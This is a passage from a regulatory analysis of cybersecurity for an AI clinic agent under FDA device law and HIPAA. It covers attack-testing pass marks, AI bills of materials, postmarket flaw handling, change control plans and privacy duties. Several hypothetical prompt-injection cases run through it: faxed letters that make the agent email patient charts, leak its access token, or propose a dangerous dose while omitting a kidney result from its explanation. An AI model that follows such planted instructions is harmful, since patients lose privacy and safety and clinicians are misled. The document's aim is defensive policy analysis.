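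Suppose a reviewer would tolerate a 5% chance of a leak over 1,000 attempts. The success rate per attempt would then have to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the vendor would need about 58,000 independent attempts with no successes. An automated attacker could run that many, but the result would cover only the kinds of attack it tried. FDA warns that controls can weaken as new attack methods emerge.

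It would be more practical to ask for a curve showing how often an adaptive attacker succeeds after one, ten and 100 attempts. A success rate means little without the number of attempts. Claude Opus 5's 2.0% on the Gray Swan test was the attack success rate after 15 attempts, or roughly 0.13% per attempt if the attempts were independent. The curve would also let a reviewer compare the agent before and after a change of model.

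For the worst outcomes, the pass mark can be zero successful attempts. The tester replaces the model with a script that requests everything the agent must never do, such as opening a second chart, writing to an unlisted address or answering the wrong patient. Ordinary software either blocks each request or doesn't, so any request that gets through is a bug to fix before sale. This test follows FDA's advice to assume the worst case. Kearns's redesign blocked every attempt to misuse its tools, which suggests that a vendor can meet this standard.

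A pass mark of zero can't cover a plausible but wrong dose, because proposing doses is the agent's job. For that threat, the vendor would need the curve and a usability test with the clinicians who sign. Companies can discuss security design with FDA staff before filing, through a Q-submission. The vendor could use one to agree on the pass marks before paying for the tests.

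## What can a software bill of materials say about an AI agent?

Much of the software in a product like the clinic agent comes from other companies and volunteers, not its vendor, and a flaw in any of it can become a flaw in the agent. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of these parts, with the maker and version of each. FDA cites URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two groups of flaws in networking and Bluetooth software that manufacturers had built into a broad range of devices. A hospital without component lists would have had no quick way to tell which of its devices contained the faulty code.

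Section 524B requires vendors of cyber devices to give FDA an SBOM, including commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. If the clinic agent isn't a cyber device, device law doesn't require an SBOM, but a clinic can ask for one in its contract.

### What the list contains

FDA recommends a set of baseline fields that a US Commerce Department process produced in 2021. The government's minimum has since grown. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in July with agencies from 13 other countries, sets out these fields for each component:

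- its name, its version and its producer (the organisation or project that made it)
- at least one standard identifier, a code that software can look up in other databases
- a hash, which is a short string computed from the component's file that changes if anyone alters the file, and the method used to compute it
- its dependencies, meaning the other components it needs in order to work
- its licence

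FDA also asks for each component's level of support, such as whether the maker actively maintains it or has abandoned it, and the date when support ends. A flaw in an abandoned component may never be fixed, so FDA recommends that vendors plan how to update or replace components whose support runs out. The vendor should report all known vulnerabilities in its components, explain how it found them and assess the risk of each.

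### Matching the list to a new flaw

A hospital would use SBOMs like this:

1. The vendor issues an SBOM with each release of its product, and the hospital loads it into its vulnerability management software.
2. Somebody finds a flaw in a component. A public database, such as the US National Vulnerability Database, publishes an entry with the component's identifier and the affected versions.
3. The hospital's software compares the entry with its SBOMs and returns every product that contains one of those versions.
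4. The hospital looks for a security advisory from the product's vendor. One format for these, Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), tells customers whether the flaw matters in that product, which may contain the faulty component but never run the faulty part.

A search of the list that finds nothing is reassuring only if the list is complete. CISA therefore recommends including components of components, at every level, and marking whether a missing detail is unknown or withheld. The hospital also needs a copy of the list. Section 524B requires the vendor to give it to the government but not to the hospital, though FDA recommends keeping it continuously available to users. A practice the size of the one using the clinic agent probably has nobody to run these searches and would depend on the vendor.

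### A sample for the clinic agent

A shortened SBOM for the clinic agent might look like this. The names are invented, the real list would be much longer, and the table leaves out hashes and licences.

| Component | Producer | Version | Identifier | Part of | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic agent | The vendor | 3.4.0 | pkg:generic/clinic-agent@3.4.0 | (top level) | Active until December 2030 |
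| Agent framework | Open-source project | 1.8.2 | pkg:pypi/agent-loop@1.8.2 | Clinic agent | Active, end date unknown |
| Chart connector | Open-source project | 4.0.5 | pkg:pypi/chart-connector@4.0.5 | Agent framework | Active, end date unknown |
| Mail connector | Open-source project | 2.3.1 | pkg:pypi/mail-connector@2.3.1 | Agent framework | Active, end date unknown |
| Model client | The model company | 2.11.0 | pkg:pypi/model-client@2.11.0 | Agent framework | Active, end date unknown |
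| Fax reader | Commercial supplier | 7.1 | pkg:generic/fax-reader@7.1 | Clinic agent | Active until June 2028 |
| Encryption library | Open-source project | 3.0.9 | pkg:generic/crypto-lib@3.0.9 | Mail connector | Ended September 2026 |

The identifiers are package URLs, a common format that combines a component's source, name and version. An FDA reviewer would probably ask about the last row, because nobody now maintains the library that encrypts the referral emails.

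The model client is a small piece of code that sends text to the language model and receives its output. The language model, which determines what the agent does, isn't on the list.

### What the sample leaves out

FDA uses the device quality regulation's definition of "component", which covers software and other parts "intended to be included as part of the finished, packaged, and labeled device" (eCFR). Several things that shape an agent's behaviour don't fit that definition well.

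| Item | Software component in FDA's sense? | What an ordinary SBOM shows |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that another company runs | Unclear. The agent can't work without it, but the vendor doesn't ship it. | The client code that calls it |
| Exact release of the model | No. It is a property of the model. | Nothing |
| Training data | No. It shaped the model but isn't in the product. | Nothing |
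| System instructions, the developer's standing text to the model | Arguably part of the device, but text rather than code | Usually nothing |
| Documents the agent searches | No for the clinic's charts and letters. A guideline library from the vendor is arguably part of the device but isn't software. | Nothing |
| Tool connectors | Yes, if the vendor ships them. One that another company runs raises the same doubt as the model. | Name and version, but not what the connector may do |

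The hosted model is the hardest to classify. The regulation's wording suggests it isn't a component, since the vendor never delivers it to anyone. But FDA says a robust SBOM includes the upstream software that the vendor's own code depends on, and the clinic agent depends on its model more than on any other software. CISA also counts AI systems and cloud services among the possible components of a product. Listing the model is therefore safer for the vendor. An open-weight model that the vendor downloaded and supplied with the agent would much more clearly belong on the list.

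Listing the model's name may not be enough. Model companies often offer dated releases alongside a general name that points to the newest one. If the clinic agent calls the general name, its model can change while the vendor's software, and therefore the SBOM, stays the same. CISA tells SBOM authors to write "unknown" for the version if the producer gives none, and for the hash if they can't get the file needed to compute it. A vendor that rents its model doesn't have that file, so it would write "unknown" for the model's hash.

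The system instructions are easier to add. An SBOM may leave out files that aren't code, but CISA allows it to include security-relevant ones, such as configuration files. A hash of the instructions would show whether they had changed without revealing their contents.

### Depending on a rented model

The quality regulation requires device makers to control their suppliers. FDA also recommends that they keep a copy of their products' source code, for example with a third party, so that they can maintain a component after its supplier stops supporting it. A vendor can do this for the mail connector, but a model company is unlikely to share a copy of its model.

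The clinic agent's unsupported encryption library still runs, and the vendor can replace it when convenient. But when a model company retires a hosted model, the agent stops working unless the vendor has already switched to another one, so the vendor has to repeat its attack tests on the replacement before the retirement date.

The vendor can reduce this dependence by insisting on a contract with a fixed release and a long notice period. It can also test a second company's model in advance. Model services commonly return the release name with each answer, and the vendor could log it to show which model read a particular fax.

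### Extended formats for AI

Most SBOMs use one of two open formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, and both now have fields for AI. CycloneDX can list a model as a component and attach a model card, a structured description of the model's training data, intended use and limitations. It can also list outside services and the data that passes to them, which suits a hosted model. SPDX has an AI profile whose fields include whether the developers used sensitive personal information in training and whether the system can act without a person. A separate SPDX profile describes datasets.

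The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have worked on which of these details to ask for. They outlined the idea of an SBOM for AI in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025). In May 2026 they listed about 50 fields in seven categories, covering the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

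These fields would fill most of the gaps in the sample. The vendor would name the model and its release, describe its training data, and show which outside services receive data from the agent. The G7 document lists protection against prompt injection as an example under security controls, but it has no field for the system instructions. The working group considered a field for how much an AI system decides by itself but left it out, though it thought the field could help in judging the damage from a compromise. That field would have distinguished a clinic agent that drafts renewals from one that sends them to the pharmacy unsigned.

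None of the G7 fields is mandatory. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum. They also find some fields, including security controls, too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They warn that uncertainty could lead companies to spend too little on transparency, or too much on data that does little to manage risk. They propose starting with a smaller set of fields, alongside a full ordinary SBOM that includes the software connecting a model to its tools. CISA's July list added no AI fields and referred readers to the G7 document.

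### How completely do people fill in these records?

The best evidence comes from public models rather than medical devices. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) studied 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The study used an open-source tool to build a CycloneDX record from each model's page and scored the records out of 100. The average score was 54, and the highest was no more than 69.

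| Field | Share of records with it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The average score makes the records look better than they are. Twenty of the 100 points are for items such as the format's name and a serial number, which every record had. Nearly every record also had something in its description field, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A hospital that checked only whether the fields were filled in would miss the placeholders.

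The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 records, although many model pages have one, so it probably missed some information. The study is also weak evidence about vendors that file with FDA, because a reviewer can ask them for missing details. The clinic agent's vendor rents a commercial model whose maker may disclose less than a typical public model page does. The vendor could fill in the model's name, but for training data it could only copy what the maker publishes.

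### Two flaws, one list

Suppose someone discovers that versions of the mail connector before 2.3.4 let a carefully written subject line add a hidden recipient. The vulnerability database entry includes the connector's identifier, and searching the bills of materials for it finds the clinic agent, which contains version 2.3.1. The clinic can stop referral emails until the vendor installs the corrected connector. In the sample bill of materials, the connector is two levels down, inside the agent framework. The US government's 2021 minimum required only top-level components, so a list that met it could have missed this one.

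If a researcher showed that the clinic agent's model follows instructions planted in faxed letters once in every 50 attempts, searching the SBOM for known vulnerabilities would find nothing, even if the SBOM listed the model. Vulnerability databases record flaws in particular versions of software, and the usual remedy is to install a later version. Susceptibility to prompt injection is a tendency in the model's behaviour, so there is no single faulty version to record.

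Vulnerability databases record some prompt injection flaws in finished products. The entry for EchoLeak, for instance, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and not the language model inside it, so another product built on the same model would not match the entry.

An SBOM also doesn't show whether the vendor has limited the damage an attack could do. If the vendor restricted the agent to one chart per letter and a fixed list of recipients, the only change in the sample might be a new version number in the top row. A clinic comparing the old and new SBOMs couldn't tell which version could email 12,000 charts to a stranger. The G7 list does have a field for security metrics, where a vendor could report how often test attacks succeeded.

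### Why listing the model still helps

The reason to list the model in an SBOM is to show which products are exposed to an attack on that model. Suppose a researcher publishes a letter that works almost every time against one release of one model. A hospital with 30 AI products from 20 vendors needs to know which of them use that release. If the SBOMs list it, a search takes minutes. If they don't, the hospital has to write to 20 vendors and wait, while attackers already have the letter. Friedman and Leiserson give rapid response as one of the main reasons for an SBOM for AI.

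FDA could also search its files for authorised devices that use the affected model. Outsiders can't do this from public documents, since even the agency's summary for UpDoc leaves out the language model.

The search would be less precise than one for a faulty library. A few companies supply most of the leading models, so a search for a popular one might return half the hospital's AI products, including some that are safe because their software blocks the harmful action. It could also miss products that use a customised copy of the model under a different name, although the G7 list addresses this by asking for a model's lineage, meaning the models it came from. The hospital would still have to ask each vendor whether its software blocks the action, but it would know which vendors to call first.

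Vendors may not want to reveal whose model they use. CISA's approach would let them withhold the name if they disclose that they are doing so, but it also allows customers to treat an SBOM without essential details as incomplete. Naming the model takes a vendor little work compared with documenting training data it has never seen. For the clinic agent, one extra row would be enough, listing the model company's name, the exact dated release, the release's planned retirement date, and a note that the company runs the model on its own servers.

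## How would flaws found after release be reported and fixed?

Listing the model on an SBOM helps a hospital find the products that share a weakness. Section 524B makes the company that filed with FDA responsible for judging how serious the weakness is and repairing it. This process suits ordinary software, where a researcher finds an error in the code, a programmer corrects it and customers install the new version. But an agent's flaw may lie in a model that the vendor doesn't own and may appear only occasionally.

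### What the vendor must do after release

Section 524B, a provision of U.S. law, requires the vendor to submit a plan to "monitor, identify, and address" vulnerabilities found after release. The plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an agreed procedure in which outsiders report flaws privately and the vendor fixes them before making them public.

The vendor must also release updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle". Updates for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks must come "as soon as possible out of cycle". The statute doesn't set a number of days for either.

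The vendor proposes and justifies its own update cycle. In its February 2026 guidance, FDA treats risk as one of the main factors in setting that cycle. A networked thermometer could generally wait longer for updates than a surgical robot, unless an attacker could use the thermometer to reach other equipment. The clinic agent connects to the EHR and outgoing mail, so its vendor would struggle to justify a long cycle.

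FDA recommends that the plan name the people responsible, list the sources they watch and set how often they check them. Those sources include researchers, vulnerability databases and the makers of third-party software. For the clinic agent, those makers would include the model company. The plan should also give a timeline for developing patches and explain how the vendor will tell customers about them.

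FDA also wants manufacturers to record what share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, how long each patch took, and how long it then took to reach every device. A cloud vendor has an advantage on the last measure because it can update its own servers without waiting for 500 practices to install each patch.

### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

Section 524B doesn't define "uncontrolled risks". FDA refers manufacturers to its older, nonbinding guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), for the meaning. Under that guidance, a risk is uncontrolled when inadequate safeguards leave an unacceptable chance of patient harm.

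The manufacturer decides whether a flaw is controlled or uncontrolled by weighing how easily someone could exploit it against how badly a patient could be hurt, on a scale from temporary discomfort to death. Some cases will fall in the middle, but FDA still wants a definite answer.

Two of FDA's examples involve the same weakness, an open communication port that the device doesn't use. In one device, the design stops anyone from installing unauthorised software remotely, so the risk is controlled. The other device has no such protection, and an attacker could interfere with its essential functions, so the risk is uncontrolled. Similarly, the same planted letter could be a controlled risk for an agent that can't change a dose and an uncontrolled risk for one that can.

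| | Controlled risk | Uncontrolled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the fix | Routine update | As quickly as possible |
| Measures until the fix arrives | Optional extra safeguards | Safeguards that reduce the risk, with advice to customers |
| Report to FDA of the correction | Generally not required | Required, with an exception |

The reporting duty comes from Part 806 of FDA's regulations, which requires manufacturers to report certain corrections and removals promptly. FDA doesn't intend to enforce it for an uncontrolled vulnerability if all four of these conditions hold:

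1. Nobody knows of a serious adverse event or death linked to the vulnerability.
2. Within 30 days of learning of it, the manufacturer tells customers, identifies interim safeguards and makes a plan to fix it.
3. Within 60 days of learning of it, the manufacturer fixes the vulnerability, validates the change and distributes the fix.
4. The manufacturer takes an active part in an information sharing and analysis organisation (ISAO), through which companies exchange warnings about threats, and gives it the notices sent to customers.

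The 30- and 60-day limits are conditions for skipping a report, not statutory deadlines. In one FDA example, a maker of implanted heart devices distributes an emergency patch within 60 days but still has to report because it doesn't belong to an ISAO. A manufacturer that leaves an uncontrolled risk in place may be violating the law whether or not it reports. Part 803, a separate rule on adverse events, requires a report if an attack may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

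### One flaw in the clinic agent

Suppose a security researcher uses invented patients to test the version of the clinic agent that proposes one of several reasonable treatments for a clinician to sign. The researcher finds that a passage in a faxed letter can make the agent propose a dose of a blood pressure drug that is normal for most adults but dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys, and leave the latest kidney result out of its explanation. This works about once in 25 attempts. The 2016 categories matter only if the flaw affects treatment, because FDA doesn't count the loss of confidential information as patient harm.

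| Stage | Who learns of the flaw | Who can act | What shows that the step worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0: the researcher writes to the vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor acknowledges the report |
| Days 1 to 10: the vendor tries to reproduce it | The model company, if the vendor tells it | The vendor and the model company | The letter succeeds in the vendor's own tests |
| Day 12: the vendor rates the risk | Nobody new | The vendor | A written assessment in the vendor's files |
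| By day 30: the vendor warns customers | The practices and the ISAO | Each practice | The practice has changed its settings |
| By day 60: the vendor releases a fix | The practices | The vendor | The attack fails in repeated tests |
| Afterwards: the vendor and researcher publish | Everyone, including attackers | Vendors with similar products | Other vendors run the same tests |

A researcher who finds a flaw might reasonably report it to the model company instead of the vendor. Section 524B binds only the company that filed with FDA, so the vendor would need a contract that requires the model company to pass the report on. FDA suggests that a vendor's disclosure procedures cover flaws that suppliers find, but it can't require a supplier that has filed nothing to take part.

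The vendor alone makes the most consequential judgment, the rating on day 12. Existing safeguards count toward that rating, so the vendor could argue that the clinician's signature keeps the risk controlled. It would then not have to report the flaw to FDA and could put the fix in its next routine update. But the signature is a weak safeguard against this letter, which works partly by hiding a result, and physicians mostly missed that kind of manipulation in Hauke and colleagues' test. "Uncontrolled" is the better rating unless the screen shows the kidney result from the EHR or the vendor has shown through testing that clinicians look for it.

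By day 30, the practices need a safeguard they can put in place themselves, outside the device's design, which FDA calls a compensating control. In one example, the manufacturer tells hospitals to disconnect a device from the network until a patch is ready. The clinic agent's vendor could tell practices to stop the agent from proposing doses based on faxes and have staff handle those faxes by hand. Merely telling clinicians to be careful would probably not be enough, because FDA considers remediation incomplete if the notice to customers gives no strategy for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

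FDA might never receive a report, because it doesn't expect one under Part 806 if the vendor meets the four conditions. FDA also recommends describing vulnerabilities in the annual reports for devices with premarket approval, but the clinic agent was cleared under 510(k) instead. FDA could still learn of the flaw from the ISAO, the researcher or the vendor's next submission.

### When the flaw appears only some of the time

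Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same letter can work on one attempt and fail on the next. If the researcher's letter succeeds in 4% of independent attempts, a vendor that tests it ten times would miss the flaw about two times in three (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). The vendor would need 74 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the letter succeed. An engineer who tries it only five times would usually see no success and could close the report as "could not reproduce" even though the flaw is real.

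The vendor's test may also use another release of the model, another patient's chart or newer instructions. The fax reader may have dropped the small print, in which case the attack never reached the model. A useful report would therefore include the original page, the text the model received, the model's release name, the contents of the test chart, and the number of attempts and successes. The vendor's logs may supply some of this.

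An occasional failure is also more serious when an attacker can cause it. In its advice on unresolved defects, FDA describes a fault that appears sporadically in normal use and seems acceptable as a software risk. An attacker might find a way to trigger it continuously, which could make the risk unacceptable. With the clinic agent, the attacker could resend or refine the letter.

The usual scoring tools don't record how often an attack works. FDA suggests the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a flaw on factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether a user has to do something. None of the 11 factors that FDA lists is a success rate. The closest is attack complexity, which is rated either high or low. A vendor might choose "high" because the letter fails 24 times out of 25, which would lower the score even though sending 25 faxes is easy. The score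 would also drop if the vendor had tried the letter too few times to confirm the flaw, because another factor is confidence in the report.

Randomness also makes it harder to show that a fix worked. If the vendor ran the letter 74 times after the fix without a success, it could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was now below its old level of 4%. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that level, 0.4%, would take about 750 tests without a success. Even then, the result wouldn't cover a reworded letter, so the vendor should also test variants. A fix in ordinary software is easier to check. If the software rejects any dose above a limit based on the latest kidney result, a scripted request for a higher dose can show whether the limit works.

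### Where AI companies and databases record these flaws

Prompt injection flaws in finished products can go through the usual process for software flaws. Microsoft could fix EchoLeak for every Copilot customer at once because it controlled the product. The clinic agent's vendor can fix its own software the same way, but not the model it rents.

Model companies usually report a model's general susceptibility to attack as a score, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Sol. A vendor can use the score to choose a model, but not to find out whether the attack in a particular letter still works. The model company may train its next model to resist that attack without any public record linking the attack to the products it affected.

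A database entry for the flaw in the researcher's letter would probably name only the clinic agent. As with EchoLeak, the entry wouldn't lead anyone to other products built on the same model. FDA recommends that a manufacturer check its whole product range when it learns of a flaw, but that check wouldn't cover other companies' products. The ISAO is better placed to spread the warning, provided that the vendor names the model and its version.

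A setting such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode resembles a compensating control, but the clinic could use it only if the vendor built the agent on a service that offers it.

### Does a fix have to change the code?

In its February 2026 guidance, FDA interprets the updates and patches that Section 524B requires as actions that modify "device code to address a cyber risk". The clinic agent's vendor has several possible fixes, and some do not fit that description.

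| Fix | Does it change device code? | Who can make it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limits based on the latest kidney result | Yes | The vendor | Blocks only errors that the vendor foresaw |
| Filter on incoming letters | Yes, if the vendor runs the filter | The vendor | A reworded letter may get through |
| New standing instructions to the model | Unclear, since they are text | The vendor | The model may not follow them |
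| New model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Hardly, if the model runs elsewhere | The model company | Other behaviour may change too |

When a model runs on another company's servers, switching to a corrected release might change only the release name in a settings file in the vendor's product. A literal reading of FDA's description could exclude that fix, even though it addresses the cause most directly.

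The practical effect is probably small. Section 524B calls for updates and patches "to the device and related systems" and doesn't mention code, and a guidance document can't narrow the statute. The 2016 guidance is also more flexible because it defines remediation as any action that reduces an uncontrolled risk to an acceptable level. An FDA reviewer would have good grounds to accept a new model as a fix.

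A more serious problem is that a code change can count as a patch even if it barely reduces the vulnerability. The vendor could block the exact sentence that the researcher used, release a new version and record the vulnerability as patched, while a paraphrase of the same letter still worked. FDA tells manufacturers to validate that a fix effectively mitigates the vulnerability. For an agent, that validation should include reworded attacks and compare their success rates before and after the change.

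### Does replacing the model affect cybersecurity?

For changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as some algorithm changes, FDA recommends a shorter filing without a new threat model or new penetration tests. The manufacturer can refer to its earlier postmarket plan, state whether any critical vulnerabilities could cause uncontrolled risks, describe how it fixed any such vulnerabilities since the last authorisation, and provide a software bill of materials (SBOM).

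The clinic agent's vendor could use it for a new model release, because the same software would still exchange text with the same company. But in Chen and colleagues' simulated hospital, changing only the model roughly tripled the success rate of attacks on one agent program.

The classification could also require more documentation for a safer model than for a weaker one. If the vendor switched to another company's model, the agent would connect to a new service. FDA lists new connectivity features among the changes that may affect cybersecurity, so the vendor would send full documentation. A new model from the same company could go through with the short version.

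A reviewer could still ask for new attack tests, but only if the vendor filed a submission. A manufacturer generally has to file only when a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A vendor that saw a new model as a routine improvement might not file, and so might never consider how much security documentation to send.

### Who controls the update?

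Section 524B makes the vendor responsible for making updates available, and FDA's recommendations mostly assume that the vendor can do so. But the guidance acknowledges that an update may have to pass through equipment the manufacturer doesn't control, and it recommends planning for components that lose support.

That advice fits a component that stays the same until someone replaces it. If the agent calls the model by its general name, an unannounced new release might fix the flaw the researcher reported or introduce another one, and the vendor would not have tested for either. Calling a specific release prevents this, but the vendor has to decide when to adopt newer ones, and the flaw may remain in the old release.

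The model company may also take too long to release a better model. FDA's 60 days start when the vendor learns of the vulnerability and do not pause while a supplier trains a new model. If the model company promised a new release in six months, the vendor would have to protect patients some other way or report to FDA. FDA sometimes accepts a compensating control as a long-term solution, as long as it makes the risk acceptable. The vendor's most dependable course is to change the parts it owns, for example by adding the kidney-based dose limit, and treat a better model as extra protection.

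### Could FDA approve model updates in advance?

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer make specified changes to an AI device without a new submission each time. The manufacturer submits the plan with its 510(k), De Novo or PMA application, and FDA reviews it with the device. FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, traces it to a December 2024 version.

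*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a three-part plan for changes. The plan lists the changes a company intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a change is on the list and the company follows the plan exactly, it can release the change and document it internally. Otherwise, it will usually need a new submission. In FDA's examples, a company could retrain patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms, but it couldn't add a new kind of prediction. A company could also make a skin-lesion tool work with more smartphones, but it couldn't turn the tool into a product for patients.

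A plan for the clinic agent might allow the vendor to move to a later release from the same model company if the release passed fixed tests. The tests could cover the accuracy of proposed doses, resistance to attack letters the developers hadn't seen, and scripted requests that the software must always refuse. The December 2024 version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the latest version. For an agent, that would prevent a gradual decline in which each release is slightly easier to mislead than the last.

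Such a plan is harder to write when the clinic agent's vendor rents its model. FDA wants the plan to cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, but the vendor can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet. Much of what FDA recommends including is about how the manufacturer will collect training data and retrain its model, and the vendor does neither. If retraining changes the model's architecture, FDA recommends justifying each change, which the vendor couldn't do unless the model company disclosed the changes.

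UpDoc's change plan is a limited precedent because its language model is not involved in calculating the dose. In the clinic agent, the model helps to choose the dose, so FDA would have more reason to be cautious. A plan limited to later releases from one company, with demanding tests, seems plausible, but a plan covering any future model from any company would be much harder to justify. The vendor could raise these questions with FDA in a Q-submission.

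The plan wouldn't give the vendor control over the model company. If the company changed the model without warning, the vendor would not have run the tests it had promised. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes a device adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. Brown and Szewczyk also report that plans should include criteria for rolling back to the previous version if problems appear. The vendor can roll back only while the model company still offers that version.

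Retirement of a model release could leave the vendor without a usable model. FDA wants a plan to state that the manufacturer won't release a change that fails its tests. If the old release is about to be retired and its replacement fails, the vendor can't both follow the plan and keep the agent running as it is. It would have to find another model, which would probably need a new submission, or switch off the functions that make the agent a medical device until FDA has reviewed the change.

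## Does privacy law cover a leak that device rules leave out?

Suppose a planted letter makes the clinic's agent email 300 patients' charts to a stranger but doesn't change any prescriptions. FDA's process for handling device flaws found after release mostly doesn't apply, because FDA designed it around physical harm to patients. Privacy law does apply, but much of it takes effect only after the records have leaked.

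### Why a pure theft falls outside the device rules

In a footnote to its 2026 premarket guidance, FDA says it generally doesn't consider the loss of confidential health information a direct impact on safety and effectiveness. Its 2016 guidance defines patient harm as physical injury or damage to health, including death, and expressly excludes the compromise of protected health information. FDA still recommends that manufacturers consider confidentiality in their wider risk management, and it reminds them that HIPAA may also apply to them.

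For the theft of 300 charts, this has several results:

- The vendor could rate the risk of patient harm as controlled, however many charts had left.
- FDA typically treats a change made solely to protect confidentiality as a "device enhancement". Such changes need no report under Part 806, as Hanson explains in *CDRH Releases Postmarket Cybersecurity Final Guidance*, a law firm's summary.
- The 30-day and 60-day limits wouldn't matter, because they apply only to uncontrolled risks.
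- Section 524B's demand for an urgent update also depends on uncontrolled risk, so the fix could wait for the next routine release.

A letter that changed one patient's dose could therefore create more work for the vendor under device law than a letter that copied all 12,000 charts. Congress didn't clearly require this difference. Section 524B calls for devices that are "cybersecure" and doesn't limit the word to threats to health, so FDA could revise its guidance to interpret it more broadly.

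There are good reasons to divide the work between a safety regulator and a privacy regulator. FDA's reviewers have no special knowledge of who may lawfully see a chart, and the privacy rules apply whether records leave through an agent, a lost laptop or a misdialled fax. A vendor also avoids answering to two agencies, with two sets of deadlines, for the same leak. The drawback is that only FDA examines a product before sale.

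FDA makes an exception for data whose disclosure could lead to patient harm, and its main example is credentials. If the letter made the clinic agent send out its own access token, the exception would apply, because a thief might use the token to change medication lists. The exception covers the data that models already protect best, as Alizadeh and colleagues' banking tests showed.

In an agent, a privacy flaw and a safety flaw may be the same flaw, contrary to another assumption behind the division. A model that follows a planted instruction to send charts may also follow one to raise a dose. Kearns's attacks changed diagnoses far more often than they leaked records, which suggests that changing a dose could be easier than stealing records. A vendor that learns of a theft should therefore test whether a similar letter can alter a renewal before it rates the risk as controlled. Such a letter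 may not work if separate software handles email and prescriptions.

### What HIPAA asks before a leak

HIPAA applies to certain organisations, whatever type of product they use. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the Privacy Rule binds "covered entities" and their "business associates". The practice is a covered entity because it is a health care provider that bills electronically. The agent's vendor is a business associate because it handles PHI for the practice, and so is the model company if it receives PHI on the vendor's behalf. HIPAA therefore covers the scheduling version of the clinic agent, which isn't a medical device, as well as the version that renews prescriptions.

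HIPAA's Security Rule for electronic PHI dates from 2003, and HHS last revised it in 2013. Under the rule, no agency reviews an AI agent before a clinic starts using it, and no controls specific to AI are named. The clinic and the vendor have to work out how the rule's general duties apply to software that reads letters from strangers.

| Duty | What the rule requires | Effect on the fax attack |
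|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Find the risks to electronic PHI and reduce them to a reasonable level | Could lead to limits on the agent, if somebody thinks of the attack |
| Access control | Admit only people and programs with granted rights | Little, because the agent has rights to every chart |
| Authentication | Verify that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be | None, because the agent is genuine and the letter's author never logs in |
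| Transmission security | Protect PHI from outsiders on its way across a network | None, because the attacker is the addressee |
| Audit controls | Record and examine activity in systems that hold PHI | May reveal the theft afterwards |
| Minimum necessary (Privacy Rule) | Make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the task needs | Supports giving the agent one chart per letter |

Risk analysis is the most relevant duty here. In *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposal to revise the rule, HHS explains that the current duty already requires an organisation to list its technology, follow how electronic PHI moves through it and identify where the data may be held. If the practice did this for the clinic agent, it would trace charts from the EHR to the vendor's servers, on to the model company, and out through email.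 Anyone who added the incoming faxes to that path would see that a stranger's text can reach the email tool.

The rule lets organisations weigh their size, their technical capabilities, the cost of a safeguard, and the "probability and criticality" of the risk, so a small practice can do less than a hospital. But cost hardly justifies leaving out a fixed list of recipients, which is cheap. Probability is a bigger problem, because an analysis based on past incidents could rate the risk as negligible. Instead of relying on past incidents, a clinic could sensibly judge how easy an attack would be, as FDA recommends to device makers.

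Many organisations don't do risk analysis properly. HHS audits from 2016 and 2017 found that only 31% of the organisations examined had safeguarded electronic PHI through risk analysis activities.

The minimum-necessary standard applies most directly to the agent's login, because it covers the practice's own use of records, including use for treatment. The practice must decide which roles need which information and make reasonable efforts to limit each role's access to that information. The standard doesn't apply when a practice discloses records to another provider for treatment, so it wouldn't limit how much of a chart the agent sends to the rehabilitation centre.

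A login that lets the agent open every chart in the practice is hard to defend where a narrower design is available and cheap. A small practice might argue that the agent does a nurse's work, and that its nurses can open any chart because any patient may phone. But a nurse would need months to read 12,000 charts, and software can copy them overnight. The nurse also needs to be able to find any patient on demand, whereas the agent could get one chart for each letter from a separate program.

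The standard may have become looser. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* describes an update to the Privacy Rule. HHS's proposed version included an exception for care coordination, and HHS issued the final update in November 2026. Even a broad exception for care coordination should cover only work on the patient in the letter, not opening 300 unrelated charts.

### Is it an unauthorised disclosure if the login is valid?

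The Privacy Rule does not permit this disclosure, even though the agent used its own account, stayed within its permissions and sent the message through the practice's mail server. The rule allows a practice to disclose PHI for listed purposes, such as treatment and payment, or with the patient's authorisation, and neither applies to emailing charts to a thief.

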